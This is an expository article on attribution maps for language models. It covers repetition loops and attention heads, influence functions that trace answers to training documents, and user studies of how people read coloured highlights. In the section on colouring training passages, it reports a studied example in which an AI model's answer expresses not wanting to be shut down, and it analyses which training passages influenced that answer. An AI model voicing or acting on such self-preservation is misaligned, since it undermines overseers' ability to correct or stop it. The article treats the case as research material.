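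Feucht and colleagues then disabled the heads. Without its 32 strongest token-level heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied word for word. Without the concept-level heads, it got worse at translating words and finding synonyms. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either change, because each group of heads could copy them alone. Disabling one group at a time would therefore make both look unimportant for that task.

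### Why loops keep going

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition feeds itself. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, along with 1,000 strings of random tokens, and repeated each one 100 times in the input of a 750-million-parameter model. For a sentence $s$ with $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, they recorded the average token probability after $n$ copies:

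$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} p(x_l \mid \underbrace{s, \dots, s}_{n \text{ copies}},\; x_{<l})$$

After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable, even in the random strings. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. It rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, which helps explain why a model gets stuck repeating itself when it always picks the most probable next token. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1.

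When the loop is strongest, deleting one copy of the repeated text at a time gives a blank map because the other copies remain. The software therefore has to delete all the copies together.

*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) shows the effect in speech models that listen and talk at the same time. Researchers inserted the word "purple", which hadn't come up in the conversation, and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more repeats in both models tested. Since the word had nothing to do with the conversation, the repeats can't be due to the topic. The result resembles contextual entrainment, in which words become more probable just by appearing in the input.

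Identical loops can have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences, and 82% of the continuations became repetitive. They then built a second set of prompts by writing each repeated phrase twice, which made the models produce the same loop by copying. The models' confidence was high from the start in the natural loops, but began low and climbed in the copied ones.

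They also estimated whether each attention head favoured the repeated token or the most likely alternative. Nearly all heads slightly favoured repetition in the natural loops, while in the copied loops most had almost no effect and a few favoured the alternative. One head that strongly favoured repetition in the natural loops favoured the alternative in the copied ones. These estimates come from reading each head's output, so they don't show what would happen if the head were removed.

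In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) took 100 texts in which Llama-3.1-8B had started to loop and disabled parts of the model at the point where the repetition began. Disabling the top 3% of induction heads (31 of 1,024) sharply reduced repetition, but disabling more brought some of it back. Disabling random heads also reduced it somewhat, so induction heads can't fully explain the repetition.

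Disabling those 31 heads also lowered the model's success at recognising patterns from ten examples by 53 to 77 percentage points. Doan and colleagues had better results with repetition neurons, units that are more active in repetitive text. Disabling these neurons in the last layers cut repetition by up to 40% but badly damaged translation. Repetition also fell when they disabled the ones in the middle layers, with little harm to performance.

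Results for one model may not carry over to another. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that repetition neurons peaked in some of the same layers as induction heads in Gemma-2B, but found no clear match in Pythia or LLaMA. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) switched on internal features linked to repetition, and the effect was largest in the small GPT-2 and weaker in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

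### What a map adds to a text search

A plain text search finds word-for-word loops quickly and reliably, without an attribution map. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, appeared at least 20 times. On competition mathematics, with the most probable token always chosen, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%.

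The search misses repetition that is reworded. In one of those responses, the model derived the same simple fact several times in different words before it began to repeat a sentence exactly. When Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the text up to that final loop, QwQ-32B continued without looping. The same prefix can cause one model to loop but not another, so an open model's map is a poor guide to why a closed model looped.

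Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for the earlier stage directly in *Circular Reasoning*. They sorted the sentences of a looping response into 200 groups according to the model's internal representations. The response began to cycle through the same few groups while its sentences were still worded differently. Attention to earlier words such as "But" and "Wait" also rose shortly before the exact repetition started. The researchers call this attention a key driver of the loops, but their comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses shows only a correlation.

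A detector based on the models' internal representations caught 64% to 76% of the loops in eight models, on average 36 to 51 sentences before the exact repetition began. It also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal responses. An attribution map could also warn a reader early by linking a sentence to an earlier one that it paraphrases, but the detector doesn't use influence scores, so its success isn't evidence that a map would work as well.

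A search also flags repetition that belongs in the answer. For example, the threes in one third written to 40 decimal places are all correct. Duan and colleagues left loops of digits out of their detector because a calculation may require them. Xu and colleagues note that names and set phrases also have to recur in a long text, and they object to software that blocks every repeated phrase. They instead trained a model on artificially repeated sentences to make each further copy less probable. Unlike a search, a map can show whether a repeated name came from the document or from the answer so far, provided the fading described above doesn't obscure this.

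### Restated evidence or empty repetition

One way to correct for the fading is to trace the second mention's credit back through the first. Suppose a method that divides up credit assigns 0.10 of the credit for the second "Keller" to the leaflet and 0.90 to the first "Keller", and assigns 0.95 of the credit for the first "Keller" to the leaflet. The leaflet's total share for the second mention is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.96.

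*Tokengeist* does this for conversations, repeating the attribution on each earlier turn the model wrote until it reaches text the model didn't write. In the main tests, the model that computed the scores hadn't written the conversations, so its attention might have reflected how it read them afterwards. The researchers therefore replayed some conversations with that model writing every reply. Tracing backwards still beat a single pass in all four replays.

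But tracing can make a repetition loop look well supported. If the first "Visitors love the museum" came from the leaflet, a method like CAGE will trace the tenth copy back through the other nine and attribute it almost entirely to the leaflet. The trace correctly finds where the words first came from, but it doesn't show why the model repeated them.

Removing the earlier mentions separates the two cases better. With the first "Keller" replaced by "a local woman", the second has a probability of 0.90 with the leaflet and 0.05 without it. Its score returns to 2.89, the same as the first mention's. With the earlier copies removed, the tenth "Visitors" has probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, and a score of only 0.41. The leaflet alone could have led the model to the name, but not to the tenth sentence about visitors.

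The restored score still measures influence, not support. A leaflet that names Keller only as the museum's architect could also make her name more probable in an answer about the library, so the reader has to check what the leaflet says about the library. If the looping sentence is in the leaflet, the model may just copy it from there again after every copy is removed from the answer. In that case it is better to keep the first copy and remove the rest. If the model would then move on to something else, the later copies were keeping the loop going.

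## Can highlights point to the training documents behind an answer?

Suppose a visitor asks when the museum opened without pasting in the leaflet, and the model still answers "1987". Unless it guessed, it learned the year from one or more training documents. Finding them is much harder than finding a sentence in the leaflet, because testing the effect of deleting a training document means training the model again without it, which is impractical for millions of documents.

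### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate how an answer's probability would change if one training document counted slightly more. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The score of a training document $z$ is

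$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $f$ is the log probability of the answer, and $L$ is the model's loss on the document, which is high when the model predicts its tokens badly. The gradient $\nabla f$ is the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise the answer's log probability fastest, and $-\nabla L$ is the direction in which training on the document pushes them. If the two directions agree, the score is positive. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how firmly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks any push against a parameter that the data hold firmly.

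A hypothetical model has two parameters. The gradient of its answer is (2, 1), and the training data constrain the first parameter with a strength of 4 and the second with a strength of 0.5.

| | Push on the parameters | Plain product with the answer's gradient | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | (1, 3) | 5 | 6.5 |
| Document B | (3, 0) | 6 | 1.5 |

Document A has the higher influence even though document B has the higher plain product, because B affects only the parameter that barely moves. Adding another copy of a document to a training set of $N$ documents changes the answer's log probability by roughly that document's influence divided by $N$.

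For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a simpler matrix and compressed it with a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent. They counted only the weights of the feed-forward blocks and held attention fixed. Computing a gradient for every training document would have taken about as much computation as the original training, so they searched only part of the corpus. For some questions they first selected the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer. They warn that this step biases the results, because it excludes passages related only in meaning. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* later searched more than 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model without such a filter.

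The formula also assumes that training stopped at a single best set of parameters, which isn't true of large models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats a score as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of how retraining without it would change the model.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, compared scores with actual retraining by fine-tuning a 14-million-parameter model 100 times, each time on a random half of a set of Wikipedia texts. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was only 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for plain gradient similarity, where 1 would be perfect. Other results are more encouraging. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, whose study of reasoning comes up below, removed the documents with the highest EK-FAC scores from a 7-billion-parameter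 model's fine-tuning data. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed documents at random or by gradient similarity. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, found that simple methods without the Hessian could match or beat standard influence functions at more than 20 times the speed, though they did worse when the data changed substantially. The scores seem to identify groups of documents that matter, but they are weak evidence about any one document.

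### Colouring a training passage

A document's gradient is the sum of the gradients for its token predictions, so its influence score also splits into one part per token. Grosse and colleagues used these parts to colour training passages. In one example, an AI assistant says it doesn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential passages for the 52-billion-parameter model was a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert, face to face with a snake. The map highlighted words such as "he" and "well", which have no obvious connection to the answer.

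The map highlights the position where the model makes a prediction, one token before the word it predicts. If a passage is influential because it teaches the model to predict "George" in "President George Washington", the map highlights "President". Each token's score also reflects the rest of the passage, because activations carry information from earlier tokens and gradients carry information from later ones. If attention heads gather the meaning of a sentence at a comma, the comma may be strongly highlighted.

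A second method in the same paper separates the two roles of a training token. As an output, it is the word the model has to predict. As an input, it is part of the context for predicting later words. Output-token influence measures how much the answer would gain if training gave more weight to predicting that one word. To calculate it, the software nudges the parameters in a direction that favours the answer and checks how much more probable each training word becomes:

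$$\frac{\log p_{\theta'}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\alpha}, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \alpha H^{-1} \nabla_\theta f(\theta)$$

Here $y_t$ is a word of the training passage and $\alpha$ is a small number. For input-token influence, the software instead estimates the effect of rescaling the token's embedding. Grosse and colleagues say they found no fully satisfying way to define what it means to remove an input token.

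In the desert story, output-token influence highlighted "monster" and "anything to drink". For the answer that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen, the first method highlighted "of" in the training passage, while input-token influence was highest on "water" and output-token influence on "hydrogen". All three maps came from the same model and passage. A dark "of" therefore doesn't show that the preposition mattered, because it may only mark the place where the model learned to write "hydrogen".

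The second set of maps is easier to read, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. The evidence for them is a visual comparison of two examples. Grosse and colleagues mostly kept the first method, which they consider good enough for finding the influential sentence or paragraph. They could learn little from whether an individual token's score was positive or negative. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) drops the sign and colours each training token by the absolute difference in its log probability between two updated versions of the model. In a factual example, this highlighted "centered on the city of Rome".

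A training passage can also support an answer but have almost no influence on it. Grosse and colleagues found that influence fell to nearly zero when a passage mentioned the answer's content before the question's. A page saying "1987 was the year in which the museum opened" might therefore score close to zero for the answer "The museum opened in 1987", although it states the same fact.

These maps show the influence of each training token on the whole answer. Kreer and colleagues instead score every pair of training token and answer token. They sample many slightly altered copies of the model and record whether the losses on the two tokens rise and fall together. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". But when they added up the pair scores to find influential passages for a whole answer, the results were hard to interpret, and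 many links joined one full stop to another. In the retraining test, the method's correlation was only 0.11.

### Reasoning questions that share documents

The kind of passage that scores highly depends on model size. In the shutdown example, the top passages for an 810-million-parameter model merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". The top passages for the 52-billion-parameter model were about survival and loneliness and shared few words with the answer.

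*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to test whether models retrieve worked answers from their training data or learn a method. For each of two Cohere models, the researchers scored 5 million training documents for their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, the slopes of lines and linear equations.

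A document that influenced the solution to one slope question tended to influence the others too, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions had no such overlap. Ruis and colleagues also searched each question's 500 highest-scored documents for its answer.

| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
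| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

Worked answers missing from the data don't fully explain the low figures for reasoning. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500. The top documents more often explained a procedure. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included code or a formula for calculating a slope. A reader who traces a calculated number to the training data will therefore probably find a method, but may not find the number itself.

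Similar layout could explain some of the overlap between questions. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, wrote the same questions in seven answer formats, including true/false and four-option multiple choice, and compared the gradients. Gradient similarity was about 0.4 for different tasks in the same type of format and about zero for the same task in different types of format. The study used fine-tuning examples and no Hessian, so the result may not apply here. Ruis and colleagues had checked for an effect of layout with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, and these mostly showed no overlap. They concluded that formatting explained some of the correlation and the procedure explained most of it.

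The 5 million documents were a sample of the training data and may have missed a rare but decisive document. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also report that, for one reasoning question, the highest-scored document was unrelated to the prompt.

### Pooling the scores by topic and format

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them over groups. They used OLMo3-7B, whose training data are public, and sorted 5.7 million of its training documents by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 groups, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. They then measured each group's average influence on four multiple-choice tests: SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations; ARC-Challenge, which tests reasoning about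 science; and two from the MMLU collection, which test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology (STEM).

SocialIQA drew on different groups from the other three tests. Its pattern across the 576 groups correlated at most 0.22 with that of any other test, while the other three correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The group labelled as literature in a customer-support format scored 16 standard deviations above average for SocialIQA and well below average for both knowledge tests. Despite the odd label, its documents are short and full of dialogue. All four tests are multiple-choice, so answer format alone can't explain the difference.

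Matlin and colleagues checked the scores with unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget chosen documents. Within each topic, they compared how much accuracy the model lost after forgetting the highest-scored documents and after forgetting random ones. The project's page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the median difference.

| Test | Extra accuracy lost by forgetting high-scored documents |
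|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 percentage points |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 |

Only the SocialIQA result is clear. The two MMLU effects are too small to distinguish reliably from zero, and on ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage. Because both sets came from the same topic, the test can't show that one topic matters more than another.

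Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing the influence of particular documents from removing the behaviour they illustrate. If forgetting a set of dialogues makes the model worse at all dialogue, its SocialIQA score may fall even if it learned the skill from other documents. *Position* (2026) recommends judging unlearning against a model trained without the documents in question, but this requires the compute-intensive retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

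### Tools that show training text beside an answer

*LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for developers that estimates how much fine-tuning examples influenced an answer. The user selects words in the answer, and the tool lists the examples with the highest and lowest scores. In the demonstration, a model sometimes gave directed-energy weapons as the cause of the 2023 Hawaii wildfires. The top result for that phrase was a social media post spreading the conspiracy theory. The user can replace the phrase with "dry weather" and compare the results for both phrases side by side.

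The tool estimates that giving the post more weight in fine-tuning would have made the phrase more probable. This doesn't show that the post supports the answer, which is false. Nor does it rule out earlier training as another source of the idea, because the tool scores only the fine-tuning data. It scores whole examples, not words, and chooses the ten keywords it displays by how distinctive they are in the listed examples, not by their influence. Guide Labs claims to trace Steerling-8B's tokens to training data, but that claim also needs to be tested by removing the data and measuring the effect.

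Other systems search the training data for text that matches or resembles the answer. Matlin and colleagues cite infini-gram and OLMoTrace among the retrieval and indexing systems that trace outputs across a whole corpus. An exact match proves that the words occur in the training data, which is more certain than any influence estimate, but it doesn't show that the model learned them from that document. The phrase "opened in 1987" probably occurs in thousands of pages about other buildings, and a search for it would miss a Spanish page that gives the museum's date. Ruis and colleagues often found answers to factual questions in influential documents in other languages. A search that compares numerical representations of meaning might find the Spanish page, but it would show only that the two texts are similar.

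A matching passage may still be more useful for checking a fact, because the reader can see whether it states the claim. Kim and colleagues note that simple word matching remains competitive with gradient methods at finding training passages that contain a given fact. A developer who wants to stop the model from repeating an error needs the influential documents instead, and these may not contain the error.

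Both kinds of tool need the training data, which many developers keep private even when they publish a model's weights. For those models, a web search can find a page that says the museum opened in 1987, but it can't show that the model was trained on that page.

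## How do people read and misread the highlights?

The software that draws a map has to turn each score into a shade. The simplest rule divides each score by the highest score in the same answer, so the top word always gets the darkest shade. Suppose that in one answer the top word is "1987", which scores 3.14 because the leaflet made it 23 times more probable. In a second answer, almost every word was already probable without the leaflet, and the top score is 0.09, for a word that the leaflet made about 9% more probable. Both words get the darkest shade, and the two answers look equally well grounded in the leaflet. On a shared scale, with 3.14 as the darkest shade, the top word of the second answer would get 3% of the full colour and look white.

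*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) describes the same problem in heat maps of images and recommends one scale for a whole set of maps. It puts the top of the scale at the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of the scores exceed, so that a few extreme scores don't make the rest look faint. If one word scored 9.13, scaling to the maximum would reduce "1987" to about a third of the full shade. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that outliers can make all the other scores look roughly equal. The percentile has to be computed from many answers, because in a four-word answer it nearly equals the highest score, and an extreme score would still make the rest look faint.

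### Negative scores, cut-offs and word pieces

*LibraGrad* (2024) describes a typical method for drawing these maps, also for images. It sets negative scores to zero, divides the rest by the map's 99th percentile, and caps the results at 1. In the museum sentence, this would leave "museum", at −0.69, as white as "in", at 0.00. Readers couldn't see that the model produced "museum" even though the leaflet's wording counted against it. Colouring by absolute values would be worse, because the leaflet would appear to support "museum".

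Many tools also leave a word uncoloured if its score is below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.10, "opened" at 0.09 gets no colour and a word at 0.11 gets a faint tint, although the two scores are nearly the same.

The software also has to merge the scores of word pieces. Suppose the tokeniser splits "1987" into "198", with a log ratio of 3.05, and "7", with a log ratio of 0.09. Their sum, 3.14, is the log ratio of the whole year, because the probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Averaging them would give 1.57 and make the year half as dark just because the tokeniser split it. Summing is therefore right for log ratios, but this reasoning doesn't apply to attention weights or gradient sizes, where summing favours words with more pieces.

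The choice between summing and averaging token scores matters more for longer units. Tenney and colleagues' tool lets the user combine token scores into words, sentences or paragraphs. For example, a 20-token sentence might have one token that scores 3.14 and 19 that score zero, while each token in a five-token sentence scores 0.2. Summing ranks the first sentence higher, at 3.14 to 1.0, but averaging ranks the second higher, at 0.20 to 0.16. A reader looking for the source of a date needs the first sentence, so summing is more useful there.

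### The same shade, read differently

Even a carefully drawn map can mislead. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 coloured sentences from online reviews. They asked the crowdworkers to imagine an AI system judging whether each review was positive or negative, with redder words having more influence on its judgment. The crowdworkers then rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the system, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were assigned at random so that all kinds of words appeared in all shades.

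The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people broadly read the map as intended. But among words in the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise is probably because longer words have a larger coloured area behind them. Participants also gave lower ratings to words in long sentences and higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning, and their ratings rose gradually over the session.

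Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. The table shows which features had a statistically significant effect on the ratings, beyond the shade itself.

| Feature | English reviews, random scores | German fact-checking, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
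| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Place of the sentence in the session | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's shade within its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strength of the word's sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Position of the word in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |
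| Frequency of the word in the language | No | No | Yes |

Word length was the only factor that had an effect in all three studies. Position, capitals and grammar had an effect there only in German, which capitalises all nouns. But the follow-up study described below found effects of capitals and grammar in English too.

The participants' comments help explain the results. One participant judged by rank, rating "Absolutely" 3 because its shade seemed to be the third darkest in the sentence. Another gave a red full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. They relied on their own view of the sentence instead of what the map showed about the model, which defeats the purpose of a map meant to reveal odd behaviour. Several treated a very pale word and an uncoloured one as different in kind, a reading that a cut-off encourages.

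In the third study, Schuff and colleagues also tested two corrections, adjusted colours and bar charts. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours and 50 with each correction. Using a statistical model of the first study's ratings, the adjusted version darkened words that people were likely to underrate and lightened those they were likely to overrate. The adjusted colours removed the drift over the session but replaced the word-length effect with a different one. The bar charts removed the word-length effect because every word gets a bar of the same width. Most of the other effects remained with both corrections. People still judged words by rank when they saw bars, although bars have a fixed top and bottom to compare with.

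There is no correct rating from 1 to 7 for a given shade of red, so these experiments show that people read the highlights inconsistently, but not how often a reader would draw a wrong conclusion.

### Neighbouring words

The words around a highlighted word also affect how people interpret it. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) put the same question to 100 crowdworkers about 150 sentences from Wikipedia. Of these workers, 64 saw random colours and 36 saw scores from SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, for a model used as a fact-checker. The researchers scaled all the SHAP scores by the largest in the whole set, so the results can't be due to scaling each sentence separately.

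With random scores, readers tended to see a medium-shaded word such as "York" as more important when "New" was darker. A darker neighbour from outside the phrase made the word seem less important by contrast. With SHAP scores, the word on the right influenced ratings within a phrase instead. Readers rated pale words closer to that neighbour's shade and medium words further from it.

Jacovi and colleagues also found effects of word length, capital letters, grammatical role and place in the session, with both random and SHAP scores. They did not test a correction for the effect of neighbouring words, and it is hard to see a simple one, because the direction of that effect changed between their two experiments. They question whether maps should colour single words at all, and claim only to show that such effects exist in one common setting.

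Such distortions could affect how people read the fading within phrases described earlier. If "Harbour" is dark and "Gallery" is pale, a reader may see the two words as more evenly coloured than they are. That would do little harm here, since the leaflet supplied the whole name.

### Highlights that the model wrote itself

A user study in *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), asked participants to decide whether an answer was right, which none of the earlier participants had to do. *HoT* prompts a model to repeat the question with tags around the key facts, and then to write its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. Software turns each pair of tags into a colour. The tags are text the model writes, like a citation, rather than influence scores, so the model may tag a fact that had no effect on its answer.

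Nguyen and colleagues collected 120 such answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a second copy of each without the highlights. They then had 63 students each judge ten answers, with up to two minutes per question. Each student saw only one of the two versions.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
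| Right answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights cut the time taken by about a quarter, but they also raised the share of wrong answers that students accepted from 28% to 45%. Results varied widely within both groups and there were few students, so the 5.7-point gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, though the 17.4-point loss on wrong answers is harder to explain that way.

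The scoring may have exaggerated both differences. Nguyen and colleagues treated a student who ran out of time as having judged the answer wrong. The group without highlights was slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised its score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones. Publishing the number of timeouts in each group would settle this.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall, because models are usually right. If a model is right with probability $m$, the expected share of correct judgements is

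$$m \times H_{\text{right}} + (1 - m) \times H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two $H$ values are the students' success rates on right and wrong answers. With the figures above, highlights come out ahead once the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Over 17 sets of questions, the estimated gain averaged 3.3 percentage points, but on SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations where the models did poorly, highlights lowered the estimate for every model.

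This calculation treats rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad. If a model is right 95% of the time, then among 1,000 answers, readers with highlights would reject about 54 fewer right answers and accept about 9 more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the subject, because accepting a wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than accepting one about football.

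The clearest example of the highlights misleading people comes from a football passage. It described three fourth-quarter field goals by one kicker, from 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model answered that he had kicked two and did not highlight the 37-yard kick. The students who accepted this answer could have found the third kick in the passage, but no highlight directed them to it.

An accurate influence map could mislead a reader in the same way. If the model overlooked the 37-yard kick, the map would leave it pale and colour the other two. The study didn't test influence scores, but two of its lessons probably apply to them. Colour directs readers to the text the model used, where they won't find what it missed, and a close match between answer and source makes the answer look checked. The effect may differ in size, because influence maps are messier than a model's own tags. An experiment could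 measure the difference by showing influence scores, the model's tags and random highlights to separate groups of readers.

Colour doesn't always make people less critical. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked solutions to school arithmetic problems. Those who read plain text detected 73.5% of errors, compared with 80.6% for those who saw text with coloured facts that appeared one step at a time, and 85.6% for those who saw a diagram of the steps. The coloured-text and diagram groups also worked slightly faster.

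Several features changed at once, so the colours alone may not have caused the improvement. The task also differed, because participants who judged a solution wrong had to name the faulty step. Zhou and colleagues drew the solutions from a pool in which nine out of ten contained a planted error. If participants saw a similar mix, they had good reason to search for mistakes. Each quantity also had the same colour wherever it appeared, which makes it easier to notice a wrong value in a calculation.

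### Explanations, sources and reliance

For comparison, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary chatbot answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

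| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high even without explanations or sources, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources raised it when Theta was right and lowered it when Theta was wrong.

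In the student experiment, highlights behaved more like explanations than like sources, although both highlights and sources point to evidence. This is most likely because the highlights marked text that the students already had, and marked the parts that agreed with the model's answer. The links in Theta's answers led to independent pages that were real and mostly accurate even when the answer was wrong, so a participant who opened one could find that it contradicted Theta. Kim and colleagues warn that poor or fake sources might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Highlights also wouldn't help when the document itself contains the error, as the altered page about the iPhone did.

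The starting points also differed. Students without highlights could still read the model's full reasoning, while participants without sources or an explanation had only a single sentence and their own guess, so adding a source could help them much more.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, participants got the answer right 37.0% of the time if they had clicked and 24.2% if they hadn't. More careful people may have clicked more, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of reading a source. Contradictions within an explanation helped people reject wrong answers without clicking. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. For example, Theta answered yes to the Brazil question but gave populations of 213 million and 430 million, the first of which is about half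 the second.

People look at evidence more when it is easy to reach. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which participants could click to open two passages of evidence beside each claim. Of the participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants who saw retrieved passages checked answers faster than those who had the full document, and about as well. Participants who saw a model's explanation of whether the claim was supported were also quick, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes.

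*HANSEL* (2026) tested interactive evidence for checking the work of AI agents that browse the web. Accuracy on wrong answers was 67.9% with the evidence and 60.7% without it, and accuracy on right answers also rose. These results show no sign that the evidence increased overreliance, but they don't rule it out, because the overall difference wasn't statistically significant.

Evidence that only looks supportive may mislead even experts. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that citations could seem supportive to physicians even when the advice was wrong. Its estimates of the harm are imprecise because wrong advice was uncommon in the study and nobody varied the citations experimentally.

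### Automatic commentary on a heat map

Some tools have another model describe the maps to make them easier to read. ELIA, a web application by Eidt and Feldhus, draws a heat map for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. A larger model that can read images then writes a commentary based on the heat map and a list of the top scores.

In one published example about the capital of France, the commentary describes a full stop, "The" and "of" as particularly significant, with a "pivotal role in shaping the output". According to the commentary, "of" also helped ensure that the model produced the accurate answer, "Paris". Someone who saw only the heat map might wonder why a full stop was so dark, but the commentary removes that doubt by supplying a reason.

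ELIA then checks its own commentary, and all of these statements passed. The first passed because the three tokens' peak scores, between 0.23 and 0.32, were above a threshold of 0.16. The statement about "Paris" passed because the average score of "of" was above 0.08. The "pivotal role" statement passed because the model that wrote the commentary rated it plausible, on the grounds that such words contribute to grammar and coherence. None of these checks deleted "of" to see whether the answer would still be "Paris".

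Across the three attribution methods in ELIA, 181 of 204 statements in the commentary (89%) passed a check against the attribution scores. Eidt and Feldhus call this rate faithfulness, but it doesn't measure whether the scores reflect what changed the model's output. They use fixed rules and numerical comparisons where possible to reduce the risk of a model approving its own claims. These safeguards can catch a misquoted score, but they can't catch an unsupported causal explanation that quotes the score correctly.

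Eidt and Feldhus had 18 students answer three multiple-choice questions about each page of the tool. Novices got 95% right, those with some experience 98% and experts 100%, and the link between experience and score wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that the commentary helped close the gap between novices and experts. But the study had no group without commentary. Nearly everyone also scored close to full marks, so a gap would have been hard to detect. Students often needed the facilitator's help and asked for summaries and tooltips. The reported results don't show whether students could spot incorrect commentary.

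### How to display a map

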